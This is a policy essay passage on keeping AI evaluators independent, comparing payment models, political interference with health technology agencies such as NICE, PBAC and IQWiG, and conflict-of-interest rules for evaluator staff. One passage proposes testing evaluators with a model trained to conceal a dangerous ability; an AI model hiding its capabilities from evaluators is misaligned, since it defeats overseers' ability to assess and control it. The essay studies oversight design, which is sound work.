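Transluce's refusal of payment is a sensible precaution because it leaves OpenAI no fee to withhold if it dislikes the report. OpenAI still covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. This support is hard to avoid when the evaluator has to work inside the company's systems, but a limit on computing could restrict how many tests Transluce can run.

The larger weakness is that access is valuable too. Transluce raises money from donors, as in its appeal *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, and an organisation that can see inside OpenAI is probably more attractive to them than one that can't. If OpenAI dropped Transluce, Transluce might lose donations along with its access. It would therefore risk some income by being candid, though less than a paid contractor would.

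Free work is also hard to expand. A non-profit can donate six weeks of staff time to a pilot, but it would struggle to do so every year for every large developer. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and somebody will have to pay for them. If only organisations with generous donors could afford to refuse fees, those donors would in effect decide who evaluated AI.

### Evidence that would settle the choice

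The closest thing to a direct test is a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and a suspicious number of auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

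The experiment strongly supports something like the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. But it changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the amount of checking at the same time, so it can't show which mattered most. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgment about whether a model is scheming.

The British skilled-person reviews could help researchers separate the effect of who pays the reviewer from the effect of who chooses it. The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. If reviewers appointed by firms were consistently more lenient than those appointed by the regulator in similar cases, the likely reason would be that the firms chose them. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that the regulator appoints reviewers itself mainly in the worst cases. They could also compare NICE's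 decisions before and after it introduced fees in 2019, although changes in its methods and in drug discounts would make the result hard to interpret.

For AI, the most convincing test would use models with known flaws. Researchers could, for example, train a model to conceal a dangerous ability and see which evaluators found and reported it. The developer would choose and pay the first group of evaluators. It would also pay the second group, but a third party would assign them. A common fund would both assign and pay the third group. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among an evaluator's routine work. That would be essential here, because an evaluator that recognised the test would know it had no client to please.

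If evaluators chosen by the developer reported 60% of the flaws and evaluators chosen by someone else reported 80%, researchers would need about 80 flaws in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if only a few evaluators took part, since each team tends to miss the same kinds of flaw repeatedly.

If the result showed that assigned evaluators do equally well whether the developer or a fund pays them, a government could skip the fund, assign each developer an evaluator and bill the developer directly. If they did better when the fund paid, its extra bureaucracy would be justified. For now, the Indian experiment and NICE's experience suggest that legislators should first take the choice of evaluator away from developers. California, Connecticut and Illinois have all left that choice to developers.

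## Political control over appointments, budgets and standards

When developers do not choose their evaluators, public officials usually do, and companies can lobby those officials. A drug company that fails to persuade an HTA committee can complain to the minister who appoints the committee's members, funds it or sets its rules. The minister may have legitimate reasons to listen, since the industry brings jobs and exports, and voters want new medicines.

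Governments have replaced an agency's committee, let its director go, cut off its funding and changed its main standard. It is often hard to prove how far companies caused these decisions, since most lobbying is private. The legal powers governments used are easier to identify, and most of them would work just as well against an AI evaluator.

### Australia replaces its drug committee

On 31 December 2000 the Australian government dissolved the PBAC and its two subcommittees. Within weeks it appointed Pat Clear, a former head of the drug manufacturers' association, to the new committee.

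*Changes to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee* (Henry and Birkett, 2001) reports that a review group had recommended choosing members from a wider range of backgrounds and limiting how long they could serve, with a transitional phase to keep the committee effective. The government's bill counted the years that members had already served, which would have disqualified the chairs of the committee and both subcommittees. The government withdrew those clauses after opposition in the Senate, but used a remaining clause about membership to remove the members of all three bodies anyway.

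Donald Birkett had chaired the committee and David Henry had chaired its economics subcommittee, so they were not neutral. But they could cite a favourable review of the committee's work by the national audit office, and a positive review of the subsidy scheme that the drug industry had partly funded. They suspected that international manufacturers had lobbied the government because low Australian prices set an awkward precedent for other countries. Their evidence is circumstantial. Since 1998 the health and industry ministers had met regularly with senior staff of the manufacturers' association in a working group, which had initiated reviews of the committee's activities.

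The health minister, Michael Wooldridge, defended the changes as a way to bring in new members with broader expertise, including knowledge of the industry. That aim is reasonable, and the industry still has a seat today, but it doesn't explain why the government had to remove the whole committee at once, without the transition that the review group had recommended.

The law still required the new committee to consider cost as well as effectiveness, and it still rejected some products. In 2006, for example, it rejected the cervical cancer vaccine Gardasil at the price first offered, even though Australian scientists had helped to invent the vaccine and many politicians wanted it. It is harder to know whether the new members were more generous in close cases.

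Fixed, staggered terms would make it much harder to clear out an AI evaluator's board in this way. Suppose the board has 12 members on six-year terms, and two of the terms end each year. A minister who wanted a friendlier board would need until the fourth year to appoint a majority. Any new limit on how long members can serve should apply only to future appointments, because a government could easily use a retrospective limit to remove particular people. A government with a large enough parliamentary majority could still change the law, but it would have to do so in public, and the Australian Senate did stop the retrospective clauses.

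### Germany lets a director's contract expire

Peter Sawicki, the first director of IQWiG, publicly criticised drug companies and pressed them to share unpublished studies with his institute. The companies complained that he was keeping new drugs off the market and that IQWiG's methods were wrong. Röggla (2010), in *Peter Sawicki’s dismissal*, notes that German academics were divided over the methods, so the complaints may not have been purely self-interested.

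In January 2010 IQWiG announced that Sawicki would leave that September, when his contract ended. The decision belonged to the institute's board, on which health insurers, doctors, hospitals and the federal health ministry had seats. The ministry also had a say in any director's appointment. The official reason for letting him go was irregularities in his expenses.

Many people at IQWiG suspected that the real purpose was to please the drug industry. The Free Democrats, who openly supported the industry, had joined the federal government the previous autumn. According to The Local, an English-language news site, a book by the journalist Ursel Sieber claims that the pressure had started even earlier. Sieber wrote that an official in the chancellor's office telephoned IQWiG in June 2009, asked when Sawicki's contract expired and made clear that the office would not tolerate an early extension.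 The chancellor's office didn't deny the call. A spokesman said its staff regularly rang the responsible departments to check on current matters.

Sieber also reported that several state economics ministers had issued a statement in June 2009 calling IQWiG counterproductive for Germany. Its wording almost exactly matched what a drug industry association had suggested. One of the ministers, Philipp Rösler, was federal health minister by the time Sawicki lost his job.

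If Sieber's comparison of the texts is right, the industry had considerable influence over what those ministers said about IQWiG. It is much less clear that Sawicki lost his job because of this influence. Röggla found that both supporters and opponents of Sawicki thought the expenses were an excuse, but he had only asked people at a medical conference in Vienna. Their opinions are evidence that IQWiG's reputation was damaged, whatever the board's real reasons were.

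The companies did not get a more lenient institute. Sawicki's successor, Jürgen Windeler, was a medical statistician who also took a strict view of evidence, and under a new law, IQWiG assessed nearly every new drug from 2011. IQWiG's staff later reported that 125 (58%) of the 216 drugs they assessed between 2011 and 2017 had no proven added benefit over existing treatment.

A rule that an agency's head can be dismissed only for good cause would not have protected Sawicki, because the board could let his contract expire. A renewable contract gives a director the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator that hopes to keep a client. Suppose the director of an AI evaluator earns £150,000 a year and hopes for a second five-year term, worth £750,000. If a harsh report on a popular company raises the chance of losing that term by 20 percentage points, the expected cost to the director is £150,000,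 before counting what they could earn elsewhere.

A single long term removes this problem. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs Britain's National Audit Office, serves for ten years and can't be reappointed. The monarch can remove the holder early only if both Houses of Parliament request it. An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement and have someone outside the government investigate any alleged misconduct and publish the findings. The public could then judge whether a problem with expenses, for example, justified removing the director.

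### Congress cuts off the money

The United States has twice created a public body to assess medical treatments and then withdrawn its support. Congress set up the National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978, partly to advise Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, on which treatments to cover. The American Medical Association objected that doctors were better placed to make these judgements. Medical device manufacturers worried that the centre would discourage insurers from paying for new products.

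The Reagan administration was cutting domestic spending and requested no 1982 funding for the centre. The administration's supporters said that the medical profession and existing agencies could do the work. Congress provided no funding either, and the centre closed in late 1981. A smaller office took over advising Medicare, but the broader assessment programme ended. Congress didn't have to repeal the law that created the centre or find fault with any of its reports.

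The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, created in 1989, came close to the same end. It funded research on which treatments worked and convened panels to write guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 one panel published a guideline on acute low back pain, advising that most patients would recover with simple measures such as mild painkillers and staying active, and that few needed surgery. Researchers funded by the agency had already questioned the evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back.

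Some spine surgeons were furious and lobbied Congress to abolish the agency. A company that made screws for spinal fusion sued to stop the guideline. In 1995, the House of Representatives voted to end the agency's funding. The Senate saved the agency, but its budget fell from $159 million to $125 million, a cut of about 21%.

The surgeons weren't the only reason for this. Republicans had won control of Congress a month before the guideline appeared and were looking for savings. They argued that the agency was wasteful and duplicated other work, and many associated it with President Clinton's failed health reforms. The agency therefore had few supporters in Congress when the guideline gave it determined opponents. In a 2003 history of the dispute, Bradford Gray, Michael Gusmano and Sara Collins treat these political changes as an important part of the explanation.

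In 1996 the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research stopped producing guidelines. Instead, it paid university centres and other groups to review evidence (assessment, in HTA terms) and left medical societies and insurers to decide what doctors should do (appraisal). Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 1999, dropping "policy" from its name.

An AI evaluator could protect its funding in much the same way, by continuing to publish test scores but no longer saying whether a model was too dangerous to release. Its reports would still be accurate and technically impressive, so outsiders might not notice that they had become less useful. A law requiring the evaluator to state a conclusion would make this retreat harder.

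Multi-year budgets would also help. If Congress had guaranteed the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research's funding for five years from 1994, the guarantee would have lasted until 1999, when Congress was willing to renew the agency under its new name. Legislators can usually reverse such a guarantee, but they have to do so deliberately, whereas opponents of an agency that is funded annually can end its funding simply by leaving it out of the next budget. A compulsory levy on AI companies would be safer still, if legislators didn't have to approve it every year.

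### British ministers take control of NICE's threshold

The most recent case is harder to judge, because the government acted openly and had a serious democratic argument. It also left NICE's staff, committees and budget alone.

When the government created NICE in 1999, it didn't set an explicit cost-effectiveness threshold. NICE formally adopted the range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004, based on its committees' past decisions. Only NICE's board could change the range. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) explains that the board had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care. Ministers had no legal power to order a change.

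In 2025 the Trump administration demanded that other rich countries pay more for medicines and threatened them with tariffs. Drug companies also complained about British prices, and Merck abandoned plans for a £1 billion research centre in London. On 1 December the British and American governments announced a deal in which Britain would raise NICE's threshold and spend more on medicines, in return for at least three years without tariffs on its medicine exports to the United States. EU Reporter's *NGOs challenge UK-US medicines pricing deal* says the deal was meant to avoid the threat of tariffs under Section 301, an American law against unfair trade practices.

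The British government had therefore promised a new threshold before it had the power to set one. Eight days later, it began a five-week consultation on whether ministers should have that power. On the day of the deal, NICE (2025) had already said that the threshold range would rise to £25,000–£35,000. NICE planned to pause the appraisal of any drug that failed under the old range but might pass under the new one.

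#### How a refusal can become an approval

Suppose a new drug costs the NHS £13,200 more per patient than current treatment and gives each patient an extra 0.4 QALYs:

£13,200 ÷ 0.4 = £33,000 per QALY

The drug's cost-effectiveness ratio is above the old range, so a NICE committee would normally have refused it. Because the ratio is within the new range, the committee can now recommend the drug if there are good enough reasons, even though the trial evidence, economic model and price have not changed.

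The new range also weakens the NHS's bargaining position. To come within the old range, the company would have had to cut the extra cost per patient to £12,000. It can now charge up to £14,000 extra and stay within the range, so the same drug could earn it £2,000 more per patient.

The money for this drug may come out of other care. pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* quotes Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, who said that spending on new branded medicines produces half as much health as spending the same amount on existing services. If that were true of this drug, treating one patient would gain that patient 0.4 QALYs and lose other patients 0.8. The NHS could avoid that loss if the Treasury gave it extra money for the drug, though the Treasury could have spent that money on the other services instead.

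#### The democratic case

The government argues that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for that choice. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025) says that the threshold should also reflect economic growth, investment and industrial policy, which are matters for ministers. NICE's legal duties concern health and social care, so it can't properly weigh patients' health against a tariff on exports.

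NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, agreed that government should decide how much to spend on health. NICE depends on the department for most of its money, so it would have been surprising if she had disagreed publicly. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation founded by the drug industry, also says that ministers should arguably make this choice. It welcomes a formal way to change a figure that had stayed the same for 20 years, but criticises the government for lacking a transparent process for reviewing evidence before future changes.

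The democratic argument for letting ministers set the threshold is strong, but it depends on what the threshold means. If it reflects the health that other patients lose when money goes to a new treatment, as NICE's manual says, ministers can't change that loss by announcing a different number. They can decide that the country should accept some loss of health in exchange for trade and investment, but voters then need to know roughly how much health they are giving up.

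The government's assessment of the new power gave no costs, on the grounds that costs would arise only when ministers used it. The government then refused repeated requests to publish its assessment of the deal itself, arguing that publication could harm policy development, international relations and commercial interests. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate. They noted that the government had estimated a cost of about £1 billion over the current spending period but had published no estimate of the total cost after that.

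#### What people objected to

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises the consultation's 203 complete responses. One question asked whether the new power should be limited to the standard threshold, and 57% of respondents disagreed, including 62% of the businesses that replied. Many of those who disagreed didn't want ministers to have any such power, but some respondents wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods, such as the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than an immediate one.

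Political interference was the most common worry, and 40% of the written answers to that question mentioned it. Respondents objected even more strongly to a proposal to end NICE's duty to consult the public about changes that follow from a ministerial direction, with 76% opposing it and 14% agreeing.

The government replied that none of these concerns justified a material change to its plans. It said that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to ministers, but could still ask how best to carry it out. The government did narrow the power, which it had first proposed for NICE guidance in general, to cover only appraisals of new treatments and a separate programme for very rare diseases. Ministers still can't tell NICE what to conclude about a particular drug.

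The businesses' answers suggest that this limit matters because once ministers can set one part of the method, companies have a reason to ask them to set others. The deal guarantees the tariff rate for only three years, so American negotiators could soon be able to press for a higher threshold again.

#### Parliament and the courts

The government made the change through regulations that become law unless Parliament votes to stop them, and neither House did. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that the regulations took effect on 24 March 2026, less than four months after the deal.

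A House of Lords committee found that the government had not explained the regulations' purpose and intended use clearly enough. A joint committee of both Houses reported that ministers had made "unusual or unexpected use" of the power Parliament had given them. The joint committee did not call the regulations unlawful, but its finding suggests that Parliament may not have intended the power to be used this way. UK Parliament's *Health and Social Care* (2026) lists a motion, signed by 38 MPs, to annul the regulations. The motion lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in April.

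Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Global Justice Now, filed a legal challenge to the regulations around the beginning of June and were then waiting for permission to proceed to a full hearing. In Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026), they call the regulations an unlawful power grab that ends NICE's independence. According to Salud y Fármacos' *Activistas presentan una impugnación legal por «apropiación ilegal de poder»* (2026), they also accuse the government of evading parliamentary scrutiny. The government maintains that it acted lawfully.

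NICE has been using the new range, and expected to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses each year, on top of about 70. The new range helped bring about the approval of Enhertu in September, which showed how much the change could matter to a particular group of patients. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry estimated in November that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That figure counts the patients who gain access to new medicines. Patients who lose other care are much harder to count, because they usually don't know why they are still waiting for an operation.

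#### Who should set the acceptable risk from AI

AI evaluation has no agreed threshold yet, but the same question will arise if it gets one. Suppose the law lets developers release a model only if an evaluator estimates that its chance of causing a disaster is below 1% a year, and the evaluator estimates 1.5% for a new model. A minister who wants to help the developer could raise the limit to 2% or quietly encourage the evaluator to lower its estimate to 0.9%.

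Raising the limit on acceptable risk and lowering the estimate of a model's risk can lead to the same release, but the public can see only the change in the limit. This is a good reason to let elected politicians set the limit and forbid them to interfere with the estimate. Setting the limit gives them a legitimate way to act on economic or diplomatic concerns, and they have to take responsibility for the decision. Evaluators are experts on what a model can do, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept.

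The British case suggests that the government should have to publish each direction with its reasons and an estimate of the extra risk, and that the legislature should have to approve it. A direction should also apply only to new evaluations, so that politicians cannot change the limit to let a model pass after it has just failed. NICE applied its new range to appraisals in progress, which was good for patients waiting for those drugs but would be a dangerous precedent for AI.

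Evaluators outside the United States would be particularly exposed to diplomatic pressure, because most frontier developers are American. British ministers had no power over NICE's threshold, but this didn't protect it, because they could acquire that power by regulation within months. An AI evaluator would be safer if only a full act of parliament could change its independence.

### What protects the present AI bodies

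None of the three government AI bodies described earlier has the full set of protections.

| Protection | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for its head | None in law | None in law | None in law |
| Dismissal only for cause | No special protection | No special protection | EU staff rules protect officials' jobs, but the Commission can move them |
| Multi-year budget | £360 million in backing, apparently over several years, but ministers can change it | No; Congress decides each year | Partly; the EU plans spending seven years ahead but sets a budget each year |
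| Published directions | Not required | Not required | Required for some changes to the rules |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to matching NICE's protection against political directions. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter safety measures, if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change that figure, but only through a published legal act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. This procedure is better than the British one for NICE in that the act can't take effect until the objection period ends or both institutions have said they won't object.

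Ministers have already redirected the British and American bodies without legislation. AISI was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it and said it would focus on security rather than on bias or free speech. Four months later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on helping industry and protecting national security. Both changes were public, and AISI has since published important tests of frontier models. But the same powers would let a less supportive minister drop the tests that developers most disliked.

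Some of the protections would be difficult to introduce in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The courts would probably also strike down a law that gave this protection to the single head of an AI agency with enforcement powers. Congress could still require the government to publish any directions it gives the agency, and could fund the agency through a levy.

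A private body can also come under political control. Brundage and colleagues want their "auditor of auditors" to resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints. The law originally let the commission remove them only for good cause, but the Supreme Court weakened that protection in 2010. In 2021, a few months after a change of president, the commission dismissed the board's chair and invited candidates for all five seats.

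Licensed evaluators would face political pressure through whoever grants their licences. In California, the Government Operations Agency will designate evaluators, and its head serves at the governor's pleasure. A governor who wanted to help a large local employer could push the agency to approve a lenient evaluator or suspend a strict one. The state's suspension procedures would be a much better safeguard if the agency had to publish its reasons.

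Ministers have the least direct control over embedded evaluators, since they don't appoint METR's staff or set Apollo Research's budget. But the government still decides which evaluators get the security clearances that some weapons tests require.

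## Keeping expert staff without conflicts of interest

An AI evaluator with a secure budget and no interference from ministers still has to find people who can do the work. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer, and some still own shares in it or hope to go back. An evaluator can manage these conflicts of interest in several ways that fall between banning all such candidates and hiring them without restrictions.

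### Four rules and what they cost

| Rule | How it works | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The expert declares an interest and the evaluator publishes it | Readers trusting a finding without knowing about the interest | Almost no expertise, but the bias remains |
| Recusal | The expert stays out of cases that affect the interest | Direct influence on those cases | Help with the cases the expert may know best |
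| Cooling-off | The expert waits before moving between a company and its evaluator | Favours to a recent or future employer | Up-to-date knowledge, and some job applicants |
| Exclusion | The evaluator doesn't appoint anyone with the interest | Nearly all influence from the interest | Everything the expert could have contributed |

Financial ties seem to influence experts, some kinds much more than others. In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined how nearly 1,400 members of FDA advisory committees voted between 1997 and 2011. A member with no financial ties had a 52% chance of voting for a company's drug. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on advisory boards for that company alone. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Companies may have picked advisers who already liked their products, so the ties may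 not explain the whole difference. Still, going by these results, a former employee with shares in one AI developer is probably a bigger risk than a consultant who has worked for several.

Some medical bodies use a milder form of recusal. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites American cardiology societies' rules for the panels that write their guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a product, or of a competing product, can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them. The panel keeps the expert's knowledge, although a persuasive expert could still sway those who vote.

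Cooling-off periods are especially wasteful of expertise in AI. If a leading developer releases a model about every two months, a former employee who had to wait two years before evaluating its models would miss about a dozen releases. A ban on joining the developer after evaluating its models wastes less expertise, because the evaluation body can use the person's knowledge while it is current. American auditing law has a one-year rule of this kind. If someone who worked on a company's audit leaves to become its finance chief, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year. An AI evaluation body with such a rule might have to pay departing staff for part of the wait, or fewer people would want to work there.

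Complaints that strict conflict-of-interest rules have made experts scarce are hard to check. In 2007 Congress limited the waivers the FDA could grant to let experts with conflicts serve on its advisory committees. Congress dropped the limit in 2012, after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill seats. But the FDA had been granting far fewer waivers than the limit allowed, so the limit probably didn't cause the difficulty.

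### NICE's external assessment groups

NICE avoids much of the problem by contracting out the review of companies' evidence. Nine groups did this work in the late 2010s. Most were at universities, though one belonged to the medical publisher BMJ and another was a private company. The groups have multi-year contracts with the NHS's research funder, so they don't lose their income when they annoy a drug company.

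The groups' main expertise is in trials, statistics and economic models, which they apply to one disease after another. They can ask doctors about each disease. A statistician can find a flaw in a survival curve without having worked for the company that produced it, so people without conflicts are much easier to find.

The reviews make a large difference to estimates of cost-effectiveness. *A Review of Issues Affecting the Efficiency of Decision Making* (Walton, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) examined 146 NICE appraisals. The review groups' preferred assumptions raised the company's estimate of the cost per QALY by a median of 32.7%, and by 41.1% for advanced cancer drugs. The average estimate rose from £31,635 per QALY to £51,644. A reviewer captured by industry would be unlikely to disagree this much. The gap doesn't prove that the groups were right, though, because companies may start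 with optimistic figures in expectation of a challenge.

The arrangement's weakness is its limited capacity. NICE did 30 appraisals in 2015 and expected to do 75 a year by about 2020. If the work were spread evenly, each of the nine groups would go from about three appraisals a year to more than eight, on top of its other work. NICE's committees were also under strain. Each appraisal took an average of 2.5 meetings, so 45 more appraisals could require over 100 extra meetings, and NICE had no plans to add committees.

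Walton and colleagues warned that this could make the appraisals less rigorous. NICE tried to save time by settling technical disputes before the first meeting, and by letting the chair make the final decision alone when a company had offered a good enough discount. The researchers doubted these changes would help much, because the companies and the groups often disagreed widely about a drug's value. They worked at York and Sheffield, which both have assessment groups, so they had first-hand knowledge of the groups' workload and also an interest in it.

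#### What happens when time runs short

Since 2022 NICE has commissioned early value assessments, which are quick reviews of promising medical devices and digital products. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), written by the University of Exeter's group, describes the strain of this work. The group gets nine weeks, including seven to produce a draft. One assessment can cover as many as 14 products, and NICE has sometimes added a product after the work began.

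Companies rarely have an economic model for the group to check, so the group usually has to build one. It also has to rely more on observational studies, which take longer to appraise than randomised trials. The group seldom has time to use careful methods of collecting experts' estimates.

As a result, some questions go unanswered. When the Exeter group reviewed digital therapy for adults with depression, it could assess the cost-effectiveness of only three of the seven products. Of the nine early value assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025, only four included a new or adapted economic model. Lovell and colleagues mostly ask for modest changes, such as clearer guidance on which shortcuts are acceptable and on when a group can say there is too little evidence to judge.

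AI evaluators face similar deadlines, and some have had much less than nine weeks. A skilled team without time to build its own tests will have to rely on the developer's, however independent its members are.

### Common rules in the European Union

In January 2025 the EU began joint clinical assessments, in which national agencies review the evidence on a new medicine together. Each country still decides price and funding for itself. Implementing Regulation 2024/2745 sets common conflict rules for the national assessors and for the doctors, patients and other experts who contribute. They must declare their interests and can be excluded if they have a conflict. Without common rules, a company could benefit from whichever country had the weakest ones.

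The EU started with cancer drugs and advanced treatments such as gene therapies, where conflicts are hard to avoid. The doctors who know a new cancer drug best have often run the manufacturer's trials. If a rare cancer has 40 leading specialists in Europe and 30 of them have recently worked with the manufacturer or a competitor, ten remain. Only three of those might have time to help the assessors.

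It is too early to tell whether the rules have made specialists scarce. The EU could answer this by publishing, for each disease, how many specialists it approached, how many had a disqualifying conflict and how many declined for other reasons. If most of them were too busy, paying them better might help more than relaxing the rules.

### The industry's seat on Australia's committee

Australia lets the industry nominate a member of the PBAC. Three trade bodies can put names forward, and the health minister can accept one or leave the seat empty. BiotechDispatch's *Industry nomination appointed to PBAC* reports that the industry needed three attempts to get a nominee accepted, partly because its first list contained only men. The minister then appointed Michelle Burke, who had recently left Bristol-Myers Squibb after many years running its efforts to get medicines subsidised.

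BiotechDispatch, which covers the industry, wrote that it could hardly imagine a better appointment than Burke. Someone with Burke's experience knows how companies prepare their submissions and how the pricing rules work. The industry's nominee also has the same legal duties as every other member and isn't there to represent companies.

There are good arguments against the seat, however. Companies can already put their case in their submissions, and the committee could ask a former executive for advice without giving them a vote. Recusal can keep a nominee out of discussions of a former employer's drug, but it works poorly for decisions about methods, such as how much uncertainty to accept in a company's evidence, because every company gains from a lenient answer. The government's appointment of a former industry lobbyist in 2001 also makes the seat look worse.

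An industry seat would be harder to defend on an AI evaluator's board than on a health technology assessment agency's. There are many drug companies, so a nominee with ties to two or three can still take part in most cases. But there are only about five leading AI developers, and almost any verdict would affect the nominee's own company or a direct competitor. A strict recusal rule would therefore exclude the nominee from almost every case.

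### How few AI evaluators there are

METR had only 35 staff in the summer of 2026. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, says METR couldn't find enough people even though it was offering salaries of up to $503,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, said it could raise the money it needed but was limited by a shortage of talent.

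METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives a rough idea of how many expert staff evaluations need. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Doing the same at five developers every quarter would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 full-time people. That is a third of METR's staff, and it would cover only one kind of risk.

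Government agencies draw on the same small pool of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) notes that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protections, and that most work in well-resourced places.

Training programmes will help eventually. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that more than 30 people in the International Programme on AI Evaluation were finishing their projects in spring 2026. That is nearly as many people as METR employs, but new graduates can't immediately replace someone who has spent five years training frontier models.

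### Shares, past jobs and job offers

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its rule that people don't evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own part of it. This is a sensible minimum. Some AI researchers own a lot of stock, and promising it to charity doesn't entirely remove the conflict, since donors may care how much their charity receives.

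The prospect of a job with a developer can create a larger conflict of interest than owning its shares. An evaluator who owned $1 million of a developer's stock would lose $10,000 if a harsh report lowered the share price by 1%. But if the developer was considering them for a job that paid $250,000 a year more than their current one for four years, and the report reduced their chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, they would lose $200,000 in expected pay.

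AEF-1's checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who have just left, have finished consulting for the developer or have a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly look back several years, and *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

These gaps affect real evaluations. During METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but still answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR's Frontier Risk Report credits a researcher who had fairly recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it assessed, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the researcher's former job. Goodfire, which studies the internals of OpenAI's models as an embedded evaluator,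 took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI's models.

None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But a reader can't know what an evaluator with no job in prospect would have written.

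METR's own policy is broader than the checklist. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest. Staff write down their conflicts in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Unlike the checklist, this test could catch a job offer or a sibling's shares. Its weakness is that METR applies it to itself. A designation body could apply the same test to every evaluator it approves, and bar people from joining a company for a year after they evaluate it.

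The EU is stricter about the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. The AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of any AI provider. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has now appointed the panel. Independence is easier to require of an advisory panel, which can draw on academics, than of a team that has to examine a company's training run in detail.

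### Evaluators who think alike

An evaluator with no shares in AI developers and no job offers from them may still think much as they do. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, express concern about "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier developers' staff (quoted in Kalkar and colleagues). The two groups often know the same people and share ideas about which AI risks matter, and this could produce an intellectual "monoculture".

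Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Banning former industry employees like her would be a poor way to prevent conflicts of interest, because it would exclude some of the industry's best-informed critics.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the links between the AI Evaluator Forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has funded much of AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies, a charity funded by their investors and a supposedly independent environmental evaluator had similar links. The comparison is a fair test of public trust, but it is less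 convincing as a prediction that the evaluators will be lenient. Many people in this network think AI could kill everyone, which gives them a strong motive to report bad news.

A more likely result is that they overlook the same risks. Evaluators who worry mostly about catastrophe may test extensively for scheming but do little to check whether a model discriminates against job applicants. The evaluators aren't all alike, though. Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, has also published a report on how models behave in conversations about mental health.

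Disclosure and recusal won't do much about an outlook that evaluators share. Evaluators can declare their stock holdings, but it would be strange to recuse everyone who is worried about AI, or everyone who isn't. Kalkar and colleagues accept that ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and call for more research. They also have an outlook of their own, as they want evaluation to cover more everyday harms.

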